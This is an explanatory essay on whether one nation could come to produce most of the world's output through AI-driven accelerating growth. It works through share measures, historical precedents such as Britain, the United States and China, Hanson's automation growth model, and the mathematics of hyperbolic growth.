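# Could one nation come to produce most of the world's output through AI-driven growth?

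## What it would mean for one nation to outgrow the rest

In writing on the economics of advanced AI, a country "outgrows the world" when it comes to produce more than all other countries combined by growing faster, without conquest. No country is close today. The United States, the largest economy at market prices, produces about a quarter of world output. The argument that AI could change this is that if AI systems and robots take over research and production, an economy may grow faster the larger it becomes. A country that starts ahead would then pull further ahead each year.

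The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its "technological and other advantages" are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious way to get one. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, Tom Davidson asked whether the leading AI country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. He also sets aside the important question of whether other countries would use force to stop a rival from pulling away.

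Producing more than half of world output would not by itself give a country a decisive strategic advantage. If it produced 51%, its rivals would together produce 49% and could build nearly as many ships, chips and power stations. Davidson argues that the same process of growth could then carry the leader to 90% or 99%, which would better fit Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

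### Measuring a country's share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces within its borders in a year. A car plant in Ohio adds to American GDP even if its owners live in Japan, whereas gross national income counts the owners' profits as Japanese income. A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by the sum of every country's GDP.

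Growth is easier to analyze with the leader-to-rest ratio, which divides the leader's output by everyone else's, than with shares of world output, which cannot pass 100%. A country with 25% of world output has a ratio of 1 to 3. If its output doubles while the rest of the world's stays the same, the ratio becomes 2 to 3 and the share 40%. A second doubling makes the ratio 4 to 3 and the share 57%. So a country that starts with a quarter of world output needs a little over one and a half doublings, relative to everyone else, to match the rest of the world combined.

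How close a country is to producing most of the world's output depends on how one converts yuan, euros and rupees into a common currency. One method uses market exchange rates. The other, purchasing power parity, adjusts for what money buys in each country. A haircut or a flat costs less in China than in the United States, so a given sum in yuan buys more there than the exchange rate implies. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which reports the results of an international survey of prices, North America's share of world output is nearly ten percentage points higher at market rates than at purchasing power parity, and the share of the high-income economies as a group is nearly sixteen points higher.

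The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses October 2026 forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts American output for the year at $32.64 trillion and Chinese output at $21.55 trillion, out of a world total of just over $128 trillion. China's economy is larger when measured at purchasing power parity, with 19.6% of world output in 2025 compared with 14.6% for the United States, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026).

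| Country and measure | Share of world output | Leader-to-rest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates, 2026 forecast | about 25% | 1 to 2.9 |
| China, market rates, 2026 forecast | about 17% | 1 to 4.9 |
| United States, purchasing power, 2025 | 14.6% | 1 to 5.8 |
| China, purchasing power, 2025 | 19.6% | 1 to 4.1 |

The last number in each row is also the factor by which the country's output would have to grow, relative to the rest of the world's, to reach half of world output. For the United States, this factor is twice as large when output is measured at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates.

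Economists disagree about which measure suits questions of power. In a September 2026 talk at a European Central Bank research conference, Paul Krugman argued for purchasing power. The Harvard economist Frankel (2026) disagrees in *Europe, the US, and China*. He argues that if the United States and China compete to put a naval base on a South Pacific island, they bid in dollars and yuan at the going exchange rate, so the price of a meal in Chongqing is irrelevant. China overtook the United States in 2017 on the purchasing-power measure, so the choice of measure determines which country counts as the leader.

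Market exchange rates and purchasing power are both relevant to a race in productive capacity. A country that must buy lithography machines or ore abroad pays world prices, so market rates matter for those purchases. Purchasing power is the better guide to how much a country can build with its own workers and steel, though the basket of goods behind it includes many things that no one would use to build a robot. Davidson's starting figure for the United States, about 25%, fits market rates. So, probably, does his statement that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. At purchasing power, the 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced together produce 39.4% of world output, and adding India's 8.2% would still leave them short of half.

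### Steady and accelerating growth

Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year. In October 2026 the IMF raised its forecast of world growth for the year to 3.1%, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). At that rate, an economy doubles about every 23 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. For example, if American output is eight times British output today, as in Davidson's illustration, then with equal growth it would still be eight times as large in a century.

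Superexponential growth means that the percentage growth rate rises over time. An economy that grows by 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 5% in the third and 6% in the fourth expands by only about 19% over the four years. If the rate keeps rising by one percentage point a year, it reaches 23% in the twenty-first year, fast enough to double output in a little over three years.

Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme kind of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises with a power of output. In the simplest version, which Davidson plots, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If output starts at 100 and takes 24 years to double, it reaches 400 in year 36, 800 in year 42 and 1,600 in year 45, by which time the steady 3.1% economy has only reached 400. The doubling times add up to 48 years, at which point the equation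 gives infinite output. No economy can produce that, so the date is better read as a deadline by which something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of energy or the exhaustion of useful inventions, must have slowed growth.

Accelerating growth does not by itself raise the leading country's share of world output. If every country's growth rate rose from 3% to 4% to 5% at the same time, their shares would not change. The leader's share rises only if each country's growth rate depends on the size of its own economy, with larger economies growing faster. Much of the dispute about whether one nation could outgrow the rest is over whether growth works this way.

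### Why AI might make growth depend on size

Economists commonly attribute an economy's output to labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and total factor productivity, which is how efficiently the economy combines the other two. Total factor productivity mostly reflects technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, explains that growth in rich countries, which already have plenty of capital, comes mainly from productivity.

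Machines need people to run them, so a second excavator is of little use to a crew with one driver. If capital earns about a third of national income, as textbooks usually assume, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. Doubling both would double output, but workers take about two decades to raise, and richer societies have not tended to raise more of them.

AI that can replace labour would lift this restriction. Computer chips running capable AI systems can do the work of engineers and managers, and robots can do the work of drivers and fitters. An economy can spend part of its output on building more chips and robots, which add to its workforce and so increase the output available to build still more. This loop is the core of Davidson's growth argument. Davidson's scenario includes the automation of physical as well as cognitive work, because an economy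 with unlimited artificial engineers but no robots would still be limited by the supply of human manual labour.

The loop alone would make growth much faster than before, but still exponential. If doubling the chips, robots and factories doubles output, and the economy reinvests the same fraction each time, every doubling takes as long as the last. Technology could make growth superexponential, because the artificial workforce also does research, and better designs let each generation of machines build its successor sooner. Davidson therefore describes the new loop as working together with feedback loops that economies already have. How much research must yield for growth to become superexponential depends on diminishing returns.

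The growth rates under discussion are far outside past experience. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task, capital becomes a substitute for labour, and the economy grows by 45% a year, doubling in under two years. Davidson judges that one country could come to produce the vast majority of world output only if growth eventually reached about one doubling every couple of years. He thinks it plausible that, near the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

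### The argument in five premises

Stated step by step, the case that one country could outgrow the world runs as follows.

1. Growth accelerates with size. Once AI and robots can do the work of people, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.
2. The acceleration depends on national inputs. A country's growth rate follows its own labour, capital and technology, and not the world's.
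3. The leader has more than half. It either starts the period of accelerating growth with a majority of world output or gains one through its lead in AI. Otherwise the remaining countries could trade among themselves as one larger economy and outgrow it.
4. Trade and copying do not equalise. Other countries fail to catch up by buying the leader's products, hiring its AI systems or imitating its inventions.
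5. Supplies and resources suffice. The leader can obtain the components, energy, land and minerals that its growth requires, at home, from dependable partners or eventually in space.

The argument needs all five premises, but securing one can undermine another. A government that wants to secure the fourth will restrict what its companies sell abroad. Foreign governments can respond by restricting their own exports, which puts the fifth at risk, since no country today makes every part of an advanced chip. The second and fourth premises also largely depend on each other. If ideas cross borders within months, invention depends on the size of the world economy and much less on the size of the leader's own.

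Resources from space could ease the shortages that threaten the fifth premise. Davidson also treats space as a separate route to outgrowing the rest, in which a country with a temporary lead seizes resources that nobody yet owns. If each country took space resources only in proportion to its existing output, this would lock in the leader's share of world output without raising it.

### Where opinion divides

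Davidson thinks the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. In the version he finds most likely, the United States and its allies act as a bloc, extending their current export controls on AI chips and leaving authoritarian countries behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, is more confident and thinks the leading country would likely outgrow the rest even with a lead of months.

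Most economists would reject the first premise. The Forethought essay itself acknowledges that most do not expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do) to speed up growth significantly. Published estimates of AI's economic effect are mostly modest. The Council of Economic Advisers collects several, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.9 to 1.6% more output in the United States after ten years and a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% more worldwide over the same period. Near the top of the range, a working paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimates 20 to 45%. These are increases in the level of output, so when spread over ten years, the Goldman Sachs figure adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, and even 45% adds less than four.

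The Council suggests that recent investment already seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because spending on AI raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That inference looks weak, because building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction whether or not the centre ever makes anyone more productive.

The low estimates have little bearing on the first premise. Except for Hanson's model, all the studies on the Council's list assume that AI replaces only part of human labour, and the Council excludes AGI from its own analysis. The low estimates therefore describe an economy in which human labour is still needed and scarce. Someone who accepts that machines could do all the work, but still expects growth to continue at about 3%, needs a further reason, either that some other input stays scarce when labour no longer is, or that research yields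 less and less however many artificial researchers work on it.

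## Steady growth leads and the largest national shares on record

A country that kept growing faster than the rest of the world by a fixed margin would eventually produce more than all other countries combined, even if its growth never accelerated. How long this would take depends mostly on the size of the margin, and economic history gives some idea of what margins countries have sustained.

### How a steady lead adds up

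Suppose the leader's output grows at a constant rate a and everyone else's combined output at a constant rate b, with growth compounding continuously. After t years the leader produces e^(a × t) times what it did at the start (e is about 2.718), and the others produce e^(b × t) times what they did. Dividing one by the other gives the rule:

leader-to-rest ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^((a − b) × t)

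How fast a country gains on the others depends only on the gap between their growth rates. A country growing at 4% while the others grow at 3% gains on them as fast as one growing at 11% while the others grow at 10%.

The number of years a leader needs to reach a given share is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's must rise, divided by the gap in annual growth rates. A country with 25% of world output has a ratio of 1 to 3, which must triple for it to reach half. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so with a gap of one percentage point (0.01) this takes about 110 years. A 90% share is a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times the starting ratio, and a 99% share is 297 times.

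| Lead in annual growth | From 25% to 50% | From 25% to 90% | From 25% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 110 years | 330 years | 569 years |
| 5 points | 22 years | 66 years | 114 years |
| 10 points | 11 years | 33 years | 57 years |
| 30 points | 3.7 years | 11 years | 19 years |

These times assume continuous compounding. With annual compounding, a leader growing 33% a year while everyone else grows 3%, a 30-point lead, would reach half of world output in 4.3 years.

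The starting share matters less than one might expect. At purchasing power parity, the United States has only 14.6% of world output, and with a ten-point growth lead it would need about 18 years to reach half, compared with 11 years from a share of 25%. Halving the lead, however, doubles every figure in the table.

Some large countries have grown about four percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for decades. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) put Japan's lead at about 4.3 points a year between 1950 and 1973, and China's at about 3.8 points between 1973 and 2001. A country that started with 25% of world output and kept Japan's lead would reach half in about 25 years.

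But Japan and China were poor countries catching up, partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Countries at the technological frontier have done much worse. The United States grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world between 1950 and 2001. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, which means it grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world.

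The Council also reports that the members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. That is more than twice the G7's average of 1.1%, but to outgrow the world, the members would have to grow faster than the world economy as a whole, which grows at about 3% a year. Their share of world output is probably shrinking, if anything.

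### One-time gains and lasting leads

A new technology can raise output once (a level effect) or raise the rate at which output keeps growing (a growth effect). In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that, in standard growth models, AI could permanently raise the growth rate, make growth accelerate without limit, or even lower the growth rate. Their example of a permanent rise is the Industrial Revolution, which took global growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

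A level effect, meaning a one-time gain in output, changes the ratio of the leader's output to the rest of the world's only once. If AI raised American output by 7% and nobody else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 1.07:3, and the American share of world output would go from 25% to about 26%. A 45% rise would take the share to about 33%. The United States would have to triple its output, while the rest of the world gained nothing, to reach half through a one-time gain.

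Most published estimates of AI's economic impact are of level effects. Besides those by Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, and Aldasoro and colleagues, the Council's list includes estimates by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Oxford Economics, McKinsey, PricewaterhouseCoopers, and Cristian Alonso and colleagues. The last column below is calculated from the United States' 25% starting share, on the generous assumption that no other country gains.

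| Estimate | Rise in output | Horizon | US share if only the US gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | 25.2 to 25.3% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 10 years | 25.3% |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | 25.3 to 25.7% |
| McKinsey (global) | 2.4 to 4.1% | long run | 25.4 to 25.8% |
| Goldman Sachs (global) | 7% | 10 years | 26.3% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (global) | 1 to 15% | 10 years | 25.2 to 27.7% |
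| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7 to 19.5% | long run | 25.9 to 28.5% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 10 years | 28.6 to 32.6% |

Three of these estimates are for the whole world, and if every country gained the same 7%, the American share would not change. The top of Alonso and colleagues' range comes from the case in which AI mainly replaces unskilled labour, which also widens the gap between rich and poor countries. For comparison, the Council cites a 2010 estimate that the information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14%. On the same generous assumption, that would have raised a 25% share to 27.5%.

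In practice a level effect arrives gradually, so for a while it looks like a growth effect. A 45% gain spread over ten years gives a growth lead of about 3.7 points a year, close to China's after 1973. The lead then ends, and the American share of world output stays at 33%. A decade of fast American growth would therefore not show whether the country was on its way to producing most of the world's output.

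Of the models on the Council's list, only Hanson's allows for full automation, which gives a far larger effect. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* makes output depend on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, and counts a machine that can do any human job as labour. Steady-state growth is then a fraction. The numerator is the growth rate of technology, plus labour's weight in production times population growth, plus computers' weight times the rate at which their price falls. The denominator is one minus the combined weights of capital and computers.

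Hanson chose numbers that he considered conservative. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. He gave labour a weight of 0.25, capital 0.5 and computers 0.02.

- Before machines can replace people, growth is (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or about 4.3% a year.
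- Afterwards labour's weight moves from people to computers, and growth is (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45% a year.

Growth jumps because a quarter of the production process switches from an input that grows at 1.5% a year to one whose price falls by about a third. The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to about 57% over a year and doubles output every 18 months. If some jobs that only humans can do remain, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months.

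The model leaves out obvious sources of delay. Hanson assumes that new machines are ready for work immediately and never wear out, and that computer prices keep halving for reasons outside the model. But he also deliberately rules out superexponential growth by assuming diminishing returns to all inputs combined. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, even a small shift of work from people to machines can make growth accelerate continually.

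Hanson's 45% is a growth rate for the world, and nothing in the model favours one country over another. If one country with 25% of world output made the transition alone while the others continued to grow at 4.3%, it would grow about 41 percentage points faster than they did, reaching half of world output in 2.7 years and 90% in about eight. If the others made the same transition a year later, the leader's share would have risen to a third and would stay there, because every country would again be growing at the same rate. With steady growth, then, a country that briefly has the technology to itself gets a lasting but one-time increase in its share, similar to a level effect. Its share would keep rising only if its larger size made it grow faster.

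### The largest shares on record

As far as anyone can tell, no country has ever produced most of the world's output. The highest share Maddison gives for any country is just under a third, measured at purchasing power parity in 1990 prices.

| Country and year | Share of world output | Leader-to-rest ratio | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, AD 1 | 32.9% | 1 to 2.0 | 32.5% |
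| India, 1700 | 24.4% | 1 to 3.1 | 27.3% |
| China, 1820 | 32.9% | 1 to 2.0 | 36.6% |
| United Kingdom, 1870 | 9.0% | 1 to 10 | 2.5% |
| British Empire, 1870 | about 22% | 1 to 3.5 | about 23% |
| United States, 1950 | 27.3% | 1 to 2.7 | 6.0% |

China around 1820 is the best candidate for the largest national share of world output in history, because the Indian figures cover a territory that several states usually shared. China and India together produced about half of world output until the early nineteenth century. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* attributes this to irrigated rice, which fed more people than other crops. When most people everywhere live near subsistence, a country's share of world output is close to its share of world population.

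The United States in 1950 is the only case in the table where a large share came mainly from high output per person. Its residents produced, on average, nearly six times as much as people elsewhere, and that multiple was still between five and six in 2001. With 4.6% of the world's population in 2001, the country would have needed a multiple of about 21 to produce half of world output. No large country has come near that with human workers. But population is a poor guide to how much a country could produce if it could build its workforce out of chips and robots.

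Conquest did not give one nation most of the world's output either. The United Kingdom, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced about 22% of world output in 1870, and the rest of the British Empire would add a little more. According to Wikipedia's *Economy of the British Empire*, India produced half of the empire's output and Great Britain, the industrial leader of the day, only 37%.

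The American share was probably higher in 1945 than in 1950, since the war had wrecked much of the industry of Europe and Japan. Maddison's tables of world output skip from 1913 to 1950, so they do not show the 1945 share. But for the United States to produce a majority of world output at its 1950 level, the rest of the world would have had to produce less than two fifths of what it did in 1950.

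Market exchange rates would give a higher American share for 1950. Today the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is about twice as high at market rates as at purchasing power parity. If this was also true in 1950, the ratio of 1 to 2.7 becomes about 3 to 4, or 43% of world output. This is a rough guess, because governments fixed exchange rates at the time and the gap between the two measures may have been quite different.

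Shares of industry can be much larger than shares of GDP. History Skills' *What was the real size of the British Empire at its peak?*, a page on an educational website, cites an estimate that Britain alone produced about 30% of the world's industrial output around 1870. The figure is second-hand, so I would not rely on it heavily. If it is roughly right, Britain's share of industry was more than three times its share of GDP, but still well below half.

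Groups of countries have produced more than half of world output. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 54% in 1913 and 57% in 1950. They had the most advanced technology and, after 1950, most of them were military allies. By 2001 their share had fallen to 45%, because output in the rest of the world grew about 0.9 percentage points a year faster. This shows that a group with a majority of world output and a technological lead can still lose its majority. It doesn't show what would happen to a closed bloc with accelerating growth, because these countries traded widely and made no general effort to keep their technology from others.

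### How far to trust the early figures

Maddison distinguished his estimates for 1820 onwards from those for earlier centuries, which involve weaker documentation and more conjecture. Dividing his output figures by his population figures shows the extent of the conjecture, since Chinese output per person comes to exactly $600 in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and Indian output per person to exactly $550 in 1500, 1600 and 1700. China's rise from 22.3% of world output in 1700 to 32.9% in 1820 therefore reflects an estimated increase in its population from 138 million to 381 million, with no change in output per person. His earlier table, *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, gives almost the same shares, but it is not an independent check because it contains the same Chinese and Indian figures.

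Later research disputes that Indian output per person stayed flat. *India and the great divergence*, which estimates Indian output from 1600 to 1871, finds that output per person fell steadily during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It was over 60% of the British level in 1600 and under 15% in 1871. If Maddison is about right for the nineteenth century, India must have been richer in 1600 than he assumed, and its share of world output higher than his 22.4%. India still would not have produced most of the world's output, because that would have required about $1,900 per person in 1600, nearly twice Maddison's figure for Britain.

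China may have come closer to producing most of the world's output in 1820. Maddison put Western European output per person at $1,204, twice the Chinese level. But the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that average incomes in China and Japan were probably comparable to Western Europe's even in the late eighteenth century, and the economic historian Paul Bairoch put China level with Western Europe in 1800. Raising only China's 1820 output per person to the Western European level would bring its share of world output to just under 50%.

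I doubt that China's share was that high. Pomeranz made the same claim for Japan and parts of southeast Asia, and Bairoch for poor countries in general, so output estimates for the rest of Asia should rise too. If output per person had been the same everywhere, China's share of world output would have equaled its share of world population, 36.6%. In his more cautious passages, Pomeranz claimed parity only for core regions such as the lower Yangtze, home to about 18% of China's people. Raising output for that region alone also gives China a share of about 37%. Maddison rejected even this as exaggerated, pointing out that Western Europe was three times as urban as China in 1800 and that Chinese life expectancy was two thirds of the European level.

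All these comparisons value the output of past centuries at 1990 prices, although people in 1820 bought very different things. Jan Luiten van Zanden checked this for the Netherlands and Java in the 1820s and found Maddison's relative levels "by and large correct". Leandro Prados, using a statistical relationship between prices and exchange rates, got quite different results for the same period. He put British output per person in 1820 slightly below the American level, whereas Maddison put it 36% above. In a chapter for the OECD, Jutta Bolt and her co-authors concluded that Maddison's 1990 benchmark is probably the best compromise for historical work, especially when combined with newer price data for the years after 1990.

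### Britain's eightfold rise

In the Forethought essay, Davidson uses Britain as a precedent for a leading country multiplying its share of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. An eightfold rise in the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the US about 72% of world output. The same rise for China, from 1:4 to 8:4, would give it two thirds.

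It is correct to apply the factor of eight to the ratio rather than to the share, since eight times a 25% share would be 200%. But the dates are a problem, because few people would date the industrial revolution to 1500, and much of Britain's rise came before the industrial revolution began. The table below uses Maddison's figures to split the period into shorter ones.

| Period | British ratio to the rest of the world | Factor | Average lead in growth |
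|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1700 | 1 to 87, rising to 1 to 34 | 2.6 | 0.5 points a year |
| 1700 to 1820 | 1 to 34, rising to 1 to 18 | 1.9 | 0.5 points a year |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1 to 18, rising to 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 points a year |
| 1870 to 1913 | 1 to 10, falling to 1 to 11 | 0.9 | −0.2 points a year |

Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's ratio rose by a factor of 3.3. The same increase today would give the United States about 53% of world output, barely a majority. Using only the half-century after 1820, when Britain's lead in growth was largest, gives 38%. The prediction of 72% therefore depends on crediting the steam engine with two centuries of growth from wool, shipping and farming.

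Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% over 400 years, which required its economy to grow only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. With the same lead, the United States would need about two centuries to go from 25% to 50%. Repeating Britain's eightfold rise in 20 years would take a lead of about 10 points a year, and repeating it in ten years would take about 21 points. Britain never came close to either, even in its best half-century.

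Britain's rise may be better measured in doublings of world output than in calendar years. World output grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, so a half-point lead meant that British output grew two and a half times as fast as the world's. Between 1500 and 1870 world output doubled a little over twice, while British output doubled five times. If AI made world output double every few years, a leader that kept the same ratio of its growth to the world's could repeat Britain's rise within a decade or so. I think this is the best case for the precedent, but it assumes that a lead in growth scales up when everyone's growth does, and we can't learn that from a single country in a slow-growing world.

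The United States is a better precedent than Britain for a large and fairly rapid rise. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose twentyfold, from 1:54 in 1820 to 1:2.7 in 1950, as its growth rate exceeded the rest of the world's by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year. Measured in logarithms, so that the parts add up, a little over 60% of this rise came from population, which grew from 10 million to 152 million as immigrants and their descendants settled the continent. Nearly half of Britain's rise between 1500 and 1870 also came from its growing share of the world's people. In both countries, output per person roughly tripled relative to the rest of the world. The remainder of each rise came from adding workers faster than others did, and a country that could manufacture workers would be doing something similar at a speed that births and immigration never allowed.

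Both countries, however, rose from about 1% or 2% of the world's output. While they were small, they could sell to markets many times their own size and buy food and materials from them. For a country with half of world output, the rest of the world's economy is only as large as its own. Britain's rise also stopped early. It began losing ground while its rivals were still building their first generation of heavy industry, and its share fell from a peak near 9% to 3.2% by 2001. *British Economic Growth and Development*, an Oxford paper on Britain's long-run growth, explains that other countries had begun to copy the Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century and were bound to grow faster than Britain while they caught up.

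## Why accelerating growth magnifies a lead

Britain lost ground because other countries could copy its methods and trade with it. Davidson's argument begins with a simpler world in which neither happens. Each country is a closed economy, and its growth rate depends on its own output according to a rule that is the same everywhere. If Y is a country's output, the rule is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+φ)

Here dY/dt is the speed at which output rises and a is a constant that all countries share. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^φ, where the exponent φ (phi) is the feedback strength. A φ of 0 gives exponential growth, and a φ of 1 gives the hyperbolic growth that Davidson plots, in which doubling output doubles the growth rate. If φ is 0.25, doubling output raises the growth rate by only 19%.

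*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) traces the equation to a 1960 paper on world population by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They pointed out that exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate populations each grow by 2% a year, so does their total. Growth that speeds up with size implies that people affect one another, for example by copying each other's inventions. Under this rule, closing a border therefore slows growth. With φ = 1, an economy growing at 3% would slow to 1.5% if a wall divided it in half.

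The easiest way to see where the rule leads is to follow Y^(−φ), which shrinks as output rises. By the chain rule it changes at a speed of −φ × Y^(−φ−1) × dY/dt, and substituting the growth rule leaves −a × φ. This speed does not depend on Y, so Y^(−φ) falls equally fast in every country, large or small. Output after t years is

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 − φ × g × t)^(−1/φ)

where g is the initial growth rate. The bracket reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after 1/(φ × g) years. Countries are like fuses of different lengths that burn at the same speed. The largest economy has the shortest fuse, and when it burns out, every other country still has some fuse left and a finite output.

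### A leader one and a half times as large

Suppose the leader produces 150 and the laggard 100, which is close to the ratio of American to Chinese output at market exchange rates. The leader initially grows at 3% and φ is 1, so the laggard initially grows at 2%. Y^(−φ) is then 1/Y, which starts at 1/150 for the leader and 1/100 for the laggard. The difference, 1/300, never changes. The leader's 1/Y reaches zero after about 33 years. The laggard's is then 1/300, so its output is 300, three times its starting level.

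| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's output | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3% | 100 | 60% |
| 10 | 214 | 4.3% | 125 | 63% |
| 20 | 375 | 7.5% | 167 | 69% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 30% | 250 | 86% |
| 32 | 3,750 | 75% | 278 | 93% |
| 33 | 15,000 | 300% | 294 | 98% |

With accelerating growth, the lead widens slowly at first. Over the first twenty years, the leader's output rises from 1.5 to 2.25 times the laggard's, compared with 1.8 times if the leader's growth rate had stayed one percentage point higher. But the ratio reaches 99 to 1 in just over 33 years, which would take about 420 years with the steady one-point advantage.

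Smaller economies do much worse. In Davidson's illustration, British output is an eighth of American output, so Britain would start with growth of less than 0.4% a year and would have grown by only 14% by the time American output diverged. If economies were closed, the United States could go from a quarter of world output to half in about 24 years, because China's output would not quite double and other countries' output would barely rise.

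Real countries don't follow this rule. Small rich countries grow about as fast as large ones, largely because they use the same technology. Under the rule, China would also pull away instead of the United States if one measures output at purchasing power parity. The rule shows how a lead grows, but it can't predict which country will have one.

### A lead measured in years

Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains accelerating growth without calculus. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. After another generation, output is 1,764.

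If a second economy follows the same path one generation later, the first produces 4 times as much as the second, then 9 times, then 49 times. The second economy stays one generation behind throughout, but the ratio between their outputs rises because each economy grows by a larger factor in each generation.

The same is true of the continuous equation. Since Y^(−φ) falls at the same speed in both countries, the laggard reaches any given level of output a fixed number of years after the leader. In the example above, the leader's equation diverges after 33.3 years and the laggard's after 50, so the lag is 16.7 years throughout.

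Davidson uses this in a footnote to the Forethought essay to work out how fast growth must become. A country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3%. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the laggard, or more than 99% of their combined output. (Davidson's lag is shorter than 16.7 years because he assumes 3% growth throughout, whereas the laggard in the example starts at 2%.)

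The factor of 128 is the leader's own growth over the previous 14 years, assuming it doubled every two years throughout. A leader that has only just reached that rate has a much smaller lead, about 7 to 1 with φ = 1. To reach 128 to 1, it must either maintain that rate for 14 years, by which time its economy will be 128 times larger, or keep accelerating.

The argument also assumes that the laggard's growth takes off 14 years after the leader's, as it would if growth took off whenever a country reached a certain size. If capable AI instead arrived in both countries on the same day and multiplied both growth rates by ten, the constant a would be ten times larger and the lag would shrink to a tenth. A 50% lead equals 14 years of growth at 3%, but less than a year and a half at 30%. The leader would still pull away if φ were positive, but its growth rate would have to rise ten times as high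 to open the same gap. So Davidson's "every couple of years" depends on an assumption about copying as much as about growth, namely that rivals have to wait more than a decade for the technology.

Kokotajlo thinks a lead of months would probably be enough, but that would require even faster growth. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. If output grew at that pace, a country six months ahead of an otherwise identical rival would produce only 1.4 times as much. To produce 99 times as much, its output would have to double about every four weeks throughout those six months. Davidson expects doubling times that short only near the limits of technology, if at all.

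### How fast the leader must be growing

The fixed lag gives an exact relation between the size of a lead and the speed of growth. The laggard's Y^(−φ) exceeds the leader's by a × φ × lag. Multiplying through by the leader's output raised to the power φ turns this into a statement about R, the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's:

leader's growth rate = (R^φ − 1) / (φ × lag)

The table applies this to a leader that starts out 1.5 times as large as the laggard and growing at 3%. It shows the leader's situation when R reaches 99, with doubling times based on the growth rate at that moment. The row for φ = 0.55 uses Roodman's estimate for the world economy since 10,000 BCE.

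| φ | Lag | Leader's doubling time at 99 to 1 | Years to get there | Leader's output, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 years | 6 weeks | 33 | 196 |
| 0.55 | 15.1 years | 6 months | 59 | about 1,060 |
| 0.25 | 14.2 years | 1.1 years | 127 | about 166,000 |
| approaching 0 | 13.5 years | 2 years | no limit | no limit |

Davidson's figure of two years corresponds to the bottom row, where growth hardly accelerates and the leader has grown at roughly its current rate for the whole lag. With stronger feedback, growth was much slower for most of the lag, so the rate at the end has to be higher to compensate.

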